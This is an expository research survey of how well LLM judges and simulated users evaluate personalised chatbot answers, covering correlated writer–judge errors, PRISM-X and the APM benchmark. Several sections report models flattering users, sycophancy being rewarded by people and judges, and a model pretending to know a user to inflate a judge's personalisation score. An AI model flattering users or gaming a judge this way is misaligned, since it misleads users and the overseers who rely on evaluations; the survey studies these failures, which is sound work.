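Several of the openly available judges gave higher ratings to answers that explicitly mentioned facts. The annotators' ratings of answers with and without such mentions differed by only 0.03 points. GPT-5.4 was close to the annotators, rating answers with mentions 0.07 points lower. Claude rated them 0.39 points lower, and it explicitly mentioned facts in only 5% of the answers it wrote. Across the five models, those that mentioned facts more often in their own answers also tended to reward mentions more as judges,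 with a rank correlation of 0.90.

With only five models, this correlation is suggestive at best. If how often a model mentions facts about the user were unrelated to how it rates such mentions, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would still occur about 8% of the time. Self-preference could also produce the pattern. A judge that favours its own answers will seem to reward mentions if it writes them often, and to penalise them if, like Claude, it rarely does. Leaving out each judge's ratings of its own answers would test this.

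Rewarding mentions doesn't fully explain the models' higher ratings either. GPT-5.4 and Claude didn't reward mentions, yet their average ratings were 0.35 and 0.25 points above the annotators'. Other surface cues may contribute, since *APM* (2026) found that judges can even reward answers that only appear to be based on knowledge of the user.

The annotators may also appear indifferent because their opposing preferences average out. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), users of AI companions distinguished between a system using what it remembers and announcing that it remembers. One described a role-play character silently repeating a familiar gesture. Another valued explicit reminders when the point of the conversation was to revisit the past. A judge that always rewards or always penalises mentions will be wrong for some users.

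### When the writer and the judge make the same mistake

A correlated error is a mistake that the writer and the judge both make, so the judge can't catch it. Suppose a model writes answers for 100 people and has to guess whether each person wants a plain or a technical one. It guesses right for 70 of them. A judge then approves each answer that is in the style the judge thinks the person wants.

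The first judge always makes the same guess as the writer. The second is also right for 70% of people, but its mistakes are independent of the writer's, so it approves 49 of the 70 right answers and 9 of the 30 wrong ones.

| Judge | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the writer's guesses | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 100% |
| Makes independent guesses | 49 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 58% |

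Neither judge produces the true figure of 70%. A test of ranking accuracy wouldn't distinguish them, because they predict what people want equally well.

The second judge's result can be corrected. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, sets out a standard formula that uses the share of right answers the judge approves and the share of wrong answers it rejects. Human labels on a sample of answers supply both shares:

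true share = (share approved + wrong answers rejected − 1) / (right answers approved + wrong answers rejected − 1)

For the second judge, this gives (0.58 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.28 / 0.4 = 70%. The first judge approves every answer, right or wrong, so the denominator is zero and no correction is possible. The method also fails if the judge's error rates depend on who wrote the answers. For example, a researcher who tested the first judge on another model's answers might find that it approves 70% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. Using those rates here would give a true share of 175%.

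The judge can also rank the worse of two systems higher. If another writer guesses right for 80 people and its mistakes are independent of the judge's, the judge approves only 62% of its answers, compared with 100% of the worse writer's.

Correlated error, unlike self-preference, doesn't depend on who wrote the text. If a person wrongly guessed that Ben wanted a plain answer and wrote one, a judge with the same mistaken belief would approve it. Hiding the writer's name or rewriting the answer in another style wouldn't help, because the judge would still be wrong about what Ben wanted.

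### Evidence that models share mistakes

Different models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors. When models acted as judges, they overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked wrong answers as right when they would have given the same answers themselves.

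In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that judges also gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, after allowing for accuracy. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama's answers were more accurate.

Two other experiments help to separate shared mistakes from favouritism. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models questions about medical images and then had them check wrong answers without knowing who had written them. The odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had written that answer. When the models solved the questions again without seeing the earlier answer, they repeated the same error, or one compatible with it, in 79% of cases. Self-preference could explain the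 higher odds of acceptance, but it can't explain the repeated errors, because the models couldn't see the earlier answer when they made them.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, instead planted errors by altering facts in source passages, for example changing a 48% rise in attendance to 35%. GPT, Grok and Gemini models answered questions from the altered passages, and the same three models then checked the answers against the originals. Each model caught these errors in its own answers about as often as the other models did, with a difference of 0.5 points and a margin of error of about two. Because the errors came from the altered passages, the judge had no reason to share them. The tasks and models in the two experiments are too different for a direct comparison, but the results fit the idea that shared beliefs can matter more than authorship.

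Choosing a judge from another company is only a partial remedy. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs from RewardBench 2, the benchmark of general quality. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of evidence is roughly:

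n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For these three, that is 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4 judges. Pairs of one leading model and one small open model had a correlation of only 0.07. However, by majority vote, a panel that mixed eleven such models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models.

How often judges make the same errors also varies with the task. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading judges overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding tasks. One judge was too strict in cases where another was too lenient.

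None of these tests measured what a particular user wants, but two papers suggest that models make similar guesses about people. In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), all twelve models drew more unsupported conclusions about users who fitted a stereotype than about users who defied one. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found that seven models' answers were moderately to strongly correlated when no profile was given, and that demographic profiles pushed most of the models towards group stereotypes.

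The relevance test in *Re-Centering Humans* supports the same conclusion. When a model builds an answer around an irrelevant fact, another model will often rate that fact as relevant. The final ratings don't include this effect, because the annotators chose the facts. In an ordinary system, where a model chooses them, the judges' ratings could be even more inflated.

### Missing personalisation that should be there

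Judges can also fail to notice when an answer isn't personalised enough. In *PERSEVALBENCH*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) wrote 403 scenarios, each with earlier conversations, a new request, one good answer and one answer with a planted error. In one scenario, a mother says repeatedly that her daughter has a severe peanut allergy and can't be anywhere near nuts. She later asks whether a gym's nutrition station would suit her daughter. The answer with the planted error recommends the station without mentioning the allergy.

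A judge sees one answer at a time and decides whether it uses the history properly, too little or too much. In a third kind of error, the answer applies the wrong fact or gives a fact the wrong weight, and the benchmark then accepts either "too little" or "too much". Two graduate students judged 100 of the scenarios under the same conditions.

| Judge | Too little: caught | Too much: caught | Wrong fact or weight: caught | Good answers wrongly flagged |
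|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators, average | 94.4% | 56.3% | 81.3% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 70.8% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 54.2% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 54.2% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 1.0% |

The first column covers only 36 cases, but the gap is large, with each annotator catching 34 and Kimi catching 23. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 but withheld its individual results, so Kimi's score is only the best reported. Kimi did better than the annotators on answers with too much personalisation, but it also flagged about a quarter of the good answers.

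The judges often noticed a problem but got its direction wrong. In 26.6% of verdicts on all under-personalised answers, they said the answer used too much of the history. A developer who trusted those verdicts would reduce personalisation where users needed more. Highlighting the relevant parts of the history raised the judges' overall error detection by only 1.5 to 4 points, so finding the information was not the main difficulty.

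This seems to conflict with *Re-Centering Humans*, where models rated too many facts as relevant. A judge with that tendency should criticise answers too often for leaving things out. One explanation is that models are poor at deciding how much a fact matters, so they give some weight to a user's creativity and too little to a child's allergy. All four judges in the table were worse at deciding how strongly or how widely a preference applied than at deciding whose it was or whether it was still current.

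The judges picked the better answer 89.0% of the time when they saw both answers together. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, the better answer scored higher in 63.0% of pairs, the two tied in 35.9%, and the worse answer scored higher in only about 1%. The five-point scale was often too coarse to separate the two answers.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 created the scenarios and answers, which could have affected the results. When Liu and colleagues had a Mistral model rewrite all the answers, the accuracy of the four judges from other families barely changed. The users are still invented, so the benchmark tests whether judges apply clearly stated needs, but real users' needs are often less clear.

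### A scorer that never sees the user

Some systems reward answers that look personalised by design. In *PrLM*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a small reward model on 5,000 pairs of answers. A language model wrote one answer in each pair with the user's past texts in its prompt and the other without them. The reward model learned to score the answer written with the past texts higher, but it reads only the question and the answer, with no information about the user.

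If Ana and Ben ask the same question, any answer gets the same score for both. The scorer can learn the typical features of answers written with a profile, which might include explicit mentions of the user, but it can't check whether an answer suits the person asking.

The training labels also rest on the assumption that an answer written with a profile is the better one, but Zhang, Liu and August's annotators found no improvement in more than half of their comparisons. The assumption is safer for PrLM's tasks (writing headlines and paper titles, and rewording tweets), where adding the user's past texts brought the output closer to what the user had written.

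The scorer supplied only a small part of the reward when PrLM trained its language model. Most came from word overlap with the user's own text, which the final test also measured, so the evaluation wasn't circular. Adding the scorer raised ROUGE-1, the overlap measure used in Pref-LaMP, by 1.0 to 2.0 points out of 100 on the three tasks. Since the scorer can't tell users apart, this gain may come from features common to many users' headlines, titles and tweets.

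## Real people and their simulated counterparts: PRISM-X

The annotators in *Re-Centering Humans* rated answers written for other people. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had people judge models personalised to them, then had a language model play each of those people in the same experiment. In 2025 they brought back 530 of the 1,500 people in the PRISM dataset, from 52 countries, who had first rated chatbots' answers about two years earlier. They used those earlier ratings to personalise the models. Participants' preferences seem to have lasted, since 92% agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave still held.

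### Four models, compared blind

| Model | How the researchers adapted it |
|---|---|
| Generic | Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged |
| Prompted | Llama with a description of the participant in its prompt |
| Pooled tuning | Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the choices of all PRISM users together |
| Individual tuning | Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same choices, with a separate representation of each user |

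The prompted model had four versions. Each used either a small or a large Llama model, with either the person's demographics alone or demographics plus GPT-4o's summary of the person's PRISM data. Each participant got one version at random.

Participants completed four trials, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each trial, they wrote one opening message, saw all four models' answers side by side and picked the best. They then chatted with all four for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each from 0 to 100 and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription. They didn't know which model was which.

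### How P-DPO tunes a model to one person

Pooled tuning used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula, but an answer's score is now how much more likely the tuned model is to write it than the original model was:

score(y) = β × log(probability of y in the tuned model / probability of y in the original model)

Suppose Ben preferred the technical answer about mortgages, and training has made the model four times as likely to write that answer and half as likely to write the plain one. With β = 0.5, the value used in PRISM-X, the gap in scores is 0.5 × (log 4 − log 0.5) = 1.04. The sigmoid converts this gap to a 74% chance that Ben picks the technical answer. Further training on this pair would raise that chance.

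P-DPO, from *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024), adds a user embedding. This is a block of numbers that goes in front of the prompt and takes up the space of ten tokens. In PRISM-X, each user's embedding is a weighted mixture of ten shared blocks, and training learns both the blocks and the weights, much as LoRe does for reward models. Every comparison counts twice:

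penalty = α × (penalty with the user's embedding) + (1 − α) × (penalty with a generic embedding)

Kirk and colleagues set α to 0.5. The second term makes the model learn what users have in common. The model also uses the generic embedding for new users, who have no ratings yet.

### What people preferred

The ratings and payments below are differences from the generic model.

| Model | Picked after the first answer | Rating out of 100 | Weekly payment |
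|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tuning | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Tuning clearly helped, but putting a profile in the prompt made the model less popular than the unmodified version. This doesn't show that prompting is ineffective in general, because Kirk and colleagues used small models and simple prompts. The prompted models also wrote the shortest answers, and adjusting for length removed their disadvantage in the rankings.

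Individual tuning scored only 1.46 points higher than pooled tuning, with a margin of error of about 1.3. The rankings show no clear difference between the two models. They imply that the individually tuned model would beat the pooled one 51% of the time, with a plausible range of 49% to 53%.

The gap also depends on how the analysis treats the roughly 7% of conversations in which a model failed to produce a proper answer. It is 4.0 points if the analysis ignores these failures, but only 0.4 to 0.9 if it drops the affected conversations, trials or participants. Adjusting for answer length cuts the 1.46 points to about 0.7.

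The experiment also does not show that this small lead came from a better fit to the individual, because no participant tried a model with somebody else's embedding. Kirk and colleagues suggest one reason pooled tuning did so well. People who ask similar questions may like similar answers, so a model trained on everyone's choices can adapt to a person's tastes from the question alone.

### GPT-4o in the participants' place

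To simulate a participant, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o the person's demographics, values and wishes for how an AI should behave. One version of the simulator read the participant's four real conversations and ranked the four models. The other held its own conversations with the models, on the same kind of topic, and then ranked them. The comparison with the human rankings covers 1,855 trials.

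The researchers first combined all the rankings into one score per model, an estimate of the model's chance of being ranked first. People's rankings gave 0.31 for individual tuning, 0.30 for pooled tuning, 0.22 for the generic model and 0.17 for the prompted one. The simulator's scores correlated with people's at 0.99 when it read the real conversations and at 0.98 when it held its own conversations.

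These correlations are based on only four scores and mostly reflect the two tuned models beating the other two. A simulator that gave both tuned models one score and both untuned models a lower one would reach a correlation of 0.95. Swapping the human scores of the top two models produces a set of scores that correlates at 0.99 with the original.

The simulator given the real conversations reversed the order of the top two models. Only the comparison between these two isolates individual personalisation, so a researcher relying on this simulator would have concluded that individual tuning made the model slightly worse. People's preference between the two models was so slight that the reversal may be chance. But the simulator's typical error in these scores was 0.010, about as large as the gap it would have needed to detect.

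The results for individuals were much weaker:

| Basis for predicting the person's ranking | Favourite model correct | Kendall's correlation with the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 0 |
| Simulator that held its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| Simulator that read the real conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

A rule that always picks the individually tuned model would be right about 31% of the time, based on that model's score of 0.31. The simulator that held its own conversations did hardly better than this rule, which ignores the person. GPT-4's 72.8% on PRISM in Dong and colleagues' test isn't comparable, because GPT-4 was choosing between two answers.

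### How both results can be true

Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer a tuned model and 40 prefer a generic one. A simulator also picks the tuned model for 60 people and the generic one for 40, but its picks have nothing to do with who likes what:

| | Simulator picks tuned | Simulator picks generic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person prefers tuned | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Person prefers generic | 24 | 16 | 40 |
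| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The simulated totals match the human totals exactly, but the simulator is right about only 52 of the 100 people, barely more than a coin toss would get. It wrongly assigns 24 people to each model, so the errors cancel in the totals. With four models and the human scores from PRISM-X, such a simulator would identify the right favourite 26% of the time.

A company deciding whether to release a tuned model needs only the totals. But a personalised reward model has to be right about Ana and Ben separately, which a high correlation across models does not guarantee.

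### Self-consistency as a ceiling

Kirk and colleagues treat the 68.8% as a ceiling on how well a simulator could do. It comes from comparing people's rankings with ratings they gave moments later, while the conversations were fresh in their minds. If people had repeated the whole trial a week later, their favourites would probably have matched less often. The figure is an especially hard standard for the simulator that held its own conversations, because that simulator had no access to the ones the person was judging.

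A judge could also exceed 68.8%. Suppose a person has one true favourite among four models, and their ranking and rating each identify it 82% of the time and otherwise pick one of the other three at random. The ranking and rating would then agree in about 0.82² + 0.18²/3 = 68% of trials, but a judge that always named the true favourite would match the ranking in 82%. Real errors are probably less independent, since someone who misremembers a conversation will misjudge it both times. Self-consistency is therefore a useful benchmark but not a strict limit, and 40.1% is far below it.

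### Position, topics and manner

Some of the simulator's errors came from the order in which the models appeared. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order, so the model in each position should have come first in about 25% of trials.

| Who ranked the models | First position won | Last position won |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| Simulator that read the real conversations | 33.8% | 15.0% |
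| Simulator that held its own conversations | 44.9% | 7.2% |

The person's favourite was listed first for the simulator only about a quarter of the time, so a simulator that picks the first position in 44.9% of trials must be wrong in at least about a fifth of them, however well it models the person's preferences. Shuffling the order removes this bias from the averages but not from any single verdict. Repeating each ranking in several orders and averaging the results would reduce the bias in each verdict.

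The simulated conversations also covered different topics. GPT-4o tended to raise familiar policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work. Only people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, immigration to the UK, or news from after GPT-4o's training data ended. Simulated users resembled one another far more than people did, especially when discussing emotional wellbeing, the topic on which real conversations varied most.

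GPT-5.4 scored the users' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits:

| Trait | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery and ready agreement | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating the model as a companion | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Disclosing personal views and experiences | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Repeating details from the profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| Naturalness | 7.28 | 2.27 |

Because of these differences, the four models gave more specific, more opinionated and more flattering answers to simulated users than to people. Over several turns, the tuned models tended to become more flattering when a real user did, but slightly less flattering when a simulated user did. Even a perfect ranking of the simulated conversations would therefore not fully reflect how the models behaved with real users.

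Other models have the same problem as GPT-4o. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on tasks where an AI agent serves a customer. The simulators gave uniformly positive feedback, while people expressed dissatisfaction, and the agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) likewise describes role-playing models as predictable, cooperative and tidy in their writing.

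### Whether better simulators close the gap

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o with a plain persona prompt is a common simulator but not the best available. They point to methods that train a model to imitate people, including HumanLM.

In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model to infer a person's beliefs, goals, emotions and stance before writing what that person would say. Another language model then scored how well the simulated text matched the person's real comment, review or message. Across six datasets, HumanLM averaged 13.2 out of 100 and the best rival averaged 10.4. On the dataset closest to PRISM-X, which contains messages to chatbots, HumanLM scored 6.1 and the best rival 5.8, though the simulators had no user profiles for that dataset. In a separate study, 111 people wrote a reply to a Reddit post and compared it with three simulated versions.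 HumanLM's version was the closest in 41.4% of cases, against 30.6% for the untrained model. Neither test measured whether the simulator could predict which of several AI answers a person would prefer.

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, did train simulators to rate the assistant. They used about 130,000 real ChatGPT conversations, for which Gemini 3.1 Pro had inferred the user's satisfaction at each turn. On 909 other conversations, the trained simulators' ratings correlated with the real users' ratings at 0.38 to 0.40. Prompted models of the same sizes reached 0.24 to 0.34, though the difference was not significant at the largest size. These simulators have no information about the individual, so they predict how satisfied a typical user would be with a conversation. That could improve the totals without helping to distinguish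 one user from another.

He, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of individual verdicts in *PERSONAJUDGE*. They recorded 32 annotators' judgements of pairs of chatbot answers and the reasons the annotators gave aloud afterwards. A language model then predicted each annotator's later judgements from up to eight of their earlier ones, choosing between the first answer, the second answer and neutral. In the recommended set-up, which included the spoken reasons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly predicted 58.1% of judgements about which answer was less harmful, against 48.2% without any earlier judgements. For helpfulness, the figures were 55.8% and 50.0%.

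He and colleagues also ran a test that PRISM-X lacks, in which they replaced an annotator's examples with somebody else's. This lowered average accuracy by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so the examples did carry some individual information. But averaged over all set-ups, the method did not significantly beat always predicting the annotator's most frequent label. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the method was right only 36% to 37% of the time, with three options to choose from. The annotators never repeated their judgements, so these results can't be compared with the annotators' own consistency.

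A larger model may not be enough either. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) found that GPT-5 and a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model were little better than a small untrained model at producing what a particular user would write. None of these studies repeated the PRISM-X test with a better simulator, but others can, because Kirk and colleagues released the paired human and simulated data.

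### What an accurate judge would measure

A judge that perfectly predicted every PRISM-X ranking would be predicting what people like after a few minutes of conversation. GPT-5.4's scores for the models' answers give some idea of what those preferences include. Sycophancy here means excessive agreement and flattery, and relationship-seeking means presenting oneself as a friend rather than a tool. The last column is the product of the other two.

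| Feature of the answers | Change with tuning | Rating points per unit | Rough contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity (1–10) | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length (hundreds of characters) | +2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy (1–10) | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking (1–10) | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The contributions are only associations. People may write more to a model they already like, for example, which would make the whole conversation longer. But participants also tended to pick longer first answers, before the conversations could diverge. Each extra 100 characters went with 57% higher odds of an answer being picked.

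Users probably benefit from more specific answers but may not benefit from flattery. By this rough calculation, the increase in sycophancy was worth 1.1 points, not far short of the 1.46 points that individual tuning added.

The simulated users had much the same tastes as people, favouring longer, more specific and more sycophantic answers, although the simulator that held its own conversations gave less credit for relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues report no significant difference in the taste for sycophancy, but a table in their appendix suggests that this simulator rewarded it slightly more than people did. Agreement with people is normally a strength in a judge, but here it means that the judge would pass on the same bias. If developers stopped the judge from rewarding flattery, it would become worse at predicting people's choices.

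Training on such judgements can also create a feedback loop. People reward flattery, tuning produces more of it, and the next ratings come from conversations with a more flattering model. Kirk and colleagues cite other research that links sycophantic AI to less considerate behaviour towards other people, and relationship-seeking AI to emotional attachment. Their experiment took participants under an hour on average, so it couldn't measure such effects.

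People's behaviour didn't fully match their stated preferences even within that hour. Ratings and offers of payment agreed on the best model 72.3% of the time, but stated preferences matched behaviour, such as which model a participant wrote to first, only 30% to 39% of the time. A judge trained on ratings would therefore often rank a different model first than a judge trained on behaviour would.

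None of these measures covers long-term benefit. Ben might give top marks to an answer that praises his plan to take out a larger mortgage, then regret taking that advice a year later. A judge could learn to predict that regret only if researchers went back to users like Ben and recorded how the advice turned out.

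## Cancelling judge bias with random preferences: APM

An answer can sound personal without drawing on anything about the user. The developers of Arbitrary Preference Mapping (APM), a benchmark released in May 2026, tested whether a judge favours such answers. They gave Qwen3.5 27B 100 prompts from UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and told it to write as if it knew the user well. The model had no information about any user, so it could not personalise its answers.

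For comparison, the same model answered with no special instructions and with instructions to be warm, and a much smaller Qwen model answered with no instructions. OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b then scored every answer separately for quality and personalisation. It graded personalisation three times: with no information about the user, with a randomly drawn list of user traits, and with an invented persona. Percentages are changes from the first column of scores.

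| What the judge scored | Qwen3.5 27B, no instructions | Qwen3.5 27B, pretending to know the user | Qwen3.5 27B, told to be warm | Qwen3.5 0.8B, no instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 8.06 | 6.46 (−19.9%) | 7.62 (−5.5%) | 4.98 (−38.3%) |
| Personalisation, judge shown no user | 1.90 | 8.89 (+369.0%) | 3.92 (+106.8%) | 1.55 (−18.0%) |
| Personalisation, judge shown random traits | 4.87 | 5.48 (+12.5%) | 5.56 (+14.3%) | 3.41 (−30.0%) |
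| Personalisation, judge shown a persona | 0.81 | 1.78 (+119.9%) | 1.10 (+36.3%) | 0.68 (−16.0%) |
| Sign-balanced style score | 5.52 | 5.42 (−1.8%) | 5.48 (−0.7%) | 5.40 (−2.2%) |

The 369% rise comes from a judge that had nothing to check the answers against, so it could only grade how personal they looked. When the judge had a list of traits, pretending raised the score by 12.5%, slightly less than warmth did. With a persona, the score more than doubled, but only to 1.78, so the judge still rated the answers a poor fit. The scale supposedly ran from 1 to 10, so the averages below 1 mean that the judge sometimes scored outside it. Most personalisation studies give the judge a profile, which made the rise from pretending much smaller, though pretending should not have raised the score at all.

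The judge also evidently mixed general quality into its grades for personalisation. The small model's personalisation scores were 16% to 30% lower than the large model's, although neither model knew anything about the user. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the judges they tested rewarded explicit mentions of true facts about the user, but that can't explain this gap, because the models had no such facts to mention.

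### Random links between traits and preferences

Pref-LaMP avoided such biases by comparing titles with ones the users had written, but people rarely write the answer they want from a chatbot. APM uses a judge and arranges the scoring so that the judge's biases cancel.

Each simulated user has traits that show in how they write, such as being anxious, verbose or tech-savvy. Answers are scored on style principles, such as being casual, gentle, elaborate or persuasive. To choose ten traits and ten principles, the developers had a judge score 10,000 UltraChat conversations on 97 candidate traits and 112 candidate principles. They dropped candidates on which nearly all texts scored alike, grouped the rest by how strongly their scores correlated, and took one from each group to limit overlap.

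A random table of numbers, C, determines which style each trait goes with. In the main experiments, C links every trait to exactly one principle, and the link can be positive or negative. Two draws might look like this for three of the traits:

| User's trait | Wants under mapping 1 | Wants under mapping 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious | Casual answers | Answers that aren't elaborate |
| Tech-savvy | Answers that aren't gentle | Casual answers |
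| Verbose | Elaborate answers | Gentle answers |

If a is the list of a user's traits, the user's preferences are p = Ca. The judge sees neither a nor C. It only scores, from 1 to 10, how far an answer shows each principle, and the benchmark combines those scores s₁ to s₁₀ with the user's preferences:

reward = p₁·s₁ + p₂·s₂ + … + p₁₀·s₁₀

*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) had already split one broad grade into narrow ones. It had a judge score each answer separately on the attributes that mattered to a user, such as empathy or technical jargon, and then took a weighted sum. The paper argued that an explicit criterion for each attribute leaves less room for bias than one overall impression. But the judge was given the user's preferred value for each attribute. Suppose it gives a well-written generic answer 4 out of 5 both for a user who wants a lot of jargon and for one who wants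 very little. A clumsier generic answer might get 3 for both users, so the first would look better personalised even though neither is personalised at all. APM has its judge rate only how much jargon an answer contains, and applies the user's preference afterwards, when calculating the score.

### Why a system that ignores the user averages zero

Suppose Ben's only trait is being tech-savvy, and C links it to elaborate answers with either +1 or −1, each equally likely. A system that ignores Ben writes an elaborate answer, and the judge scores it 8 for elaborateness. The reward is +8 under one mapping and −8 under the other, so the average is zero. If the judge overrates the answer at 10, the rewards are +10 and −10, which still average zero.

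APM's first theorem generalises this example. For a system that doesn't use the user's history, the expected reward is zero, whatever the judge's bias, under two conditions:

1. Every entry of C averages zero over the random draws.
2. C is independent of the user's traits, the prompt and the system's answer.

To prove it, write the reward as a sum of terms, one for each pair of a principle j and a trait i. Each term is the judge's score s for the principle, times the entry of C that links the two, times the user's value for the trait:

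s_j × C_ji × a_i

The judge isn't given C, so its score depends only on things that are independent of C. The average of each term is therefore the average of C_ji multiplied by the average of s_j × a_i. Since C_ji averages zero, each term does too, and so does the sum. This holds regardless of how accurate the scores are.

A zero average doesn't guarantee a 50% win rate. If an entry of C were +1 two-thirds of the time and −2 one-third of the time, it would average zero, but an answer that was always more elaborate than its rival would win two-thirds of comparisons. A second theorem therefore requires each set of user preferences to be as likely as its exact opposite. The difference between two answers' rewards is then equally likely to be positive or negative, so each answer wins half the time if ties count as half a win.

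The second condition of the first theorem matters because the prompt to be answered is also written in the user's style. An ordinary model that mirrors this style, replying casually to casual prompts, still earns zero reward on average, though a judge might score it highly in an ordinary evaluation. But a system trained on feedback from the same mapping is no longer independent of C. It could learn that tech-savvy wording calls for an elaborate answer and earn a positive reward without reading the history.

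The last row of the first table shows the same cancellation without any users. The developers took the judge's score for each answer on each principle and, half the time at random, replaced it with 11 minus the score, so that an 8 became a 3. All four sets of answers averaged close to the midpoint of 5.5. The random reversals guarantee this, apart from chance variation, so the result is mainly a check on the method. A perfectly personalised answer would also have averaged 5.5, because the reversals didn't depend on anyone's preferences.

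### Results over ten mappings

The developers drew ten mappings and ran the benchmark separately on each, with 4,000 training users and 1,000 test users. Each user's history consisted of two prompts that gpt-oss-120b had rewritten to show the user's trait. A method had to learn the mapping from the training users, then recognise a test user's trait from their two prompts.

In the routing method, a language model writes answers that follow each principle and answers that oppose it. The method uses judge scores for these answers to find the principle each training user cares about most and whether that user prefers it followed or opposed. A small classifier learns to predict both from the user's prompts, and the language model then writes in the predicted style. The two retrieval methods look up similar training users and add either examples or a written summary to the prompt. Prompt optimisation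 turns the history into a learned vector that steers the model, and the developers tested it only on the smaller model.

The win–loss ratio is wins divided by losses against a reference answer, so 1 means no advantage. The gain is the average difference in reward. "Told the true style" means routing with a perfect classifier.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, win–loss | Gain | Qwen3.5 27B, win–loss | Gain |
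|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 1.01 | +0.01 | 1.04 | +0.02 |
| Retrieval with examples | 0.99 | +0.01 | 1.17 | +0.22 |
| Retrieval with summaries | 0.98 | −0.02 | 1.16 | +0.26 |
| Prompt optimisation | 1.00 | −0.01 | – | – |
| Routing | 1.40 | +0.65 | 1.79 | +1.11 |
| Told the true style | 1.64 | +1.00 | 2.88 | +1.93 |

The unpersonalised models had ratios close to 1, as the theorem predicts. Routing's ratio of 1.79 means it won about 64% of the comparisons that had a winner. Even a system told the true style won only 74%, partly because short factual questions leave little room for style and the reference answer sometimes suits the user by chance. Retrieval's advantage on the larger model was small but probably real, since the ratios varied by only about 0.09 between mappings.

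Routing needed a lot of data from other people. With Qwen, its gain rose from 0.38 with 500 training users to 1.11 with 4,000. A longer history also helped, raising the ratio to 2.21 with four prompts per user. The scores also depend on the benchmark's settings. Routing's ratio was 4.61 with two traits and two principles instead of ten of each, so a ratio of 1.79 is hard to interpret without knowing the settings.

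A score based only on style also misses other damage. Routing lowered Qwen's accuracy from 92.9% to 78.8% on BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering, and by 10.5 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The developers describe the changes on such tests as generally small, but in a real product a 14-point drop could easily outweigh the benefit of a better tone.

### Judge errors that don't cancel

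The theorem guarantees a fair starting point, but not an accurate measure of how far a personalised system rises above it. Suppose a system has correctly worked out what Ben wants under each mapping. It writes an elaborate answer when the link is positive and a brief one when it is negative. Its average reward is half the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers:

| Judge | Elaborate answer | Brief answer | Average reward |
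|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 8 | 2 | +3 |
| Adds 1 to every score | 9 | 3 | +3 |
| Exaggerates the difference | 10 | 1 | +4.5 |
| Can't tell them apart | 5 | 5 | 0 |

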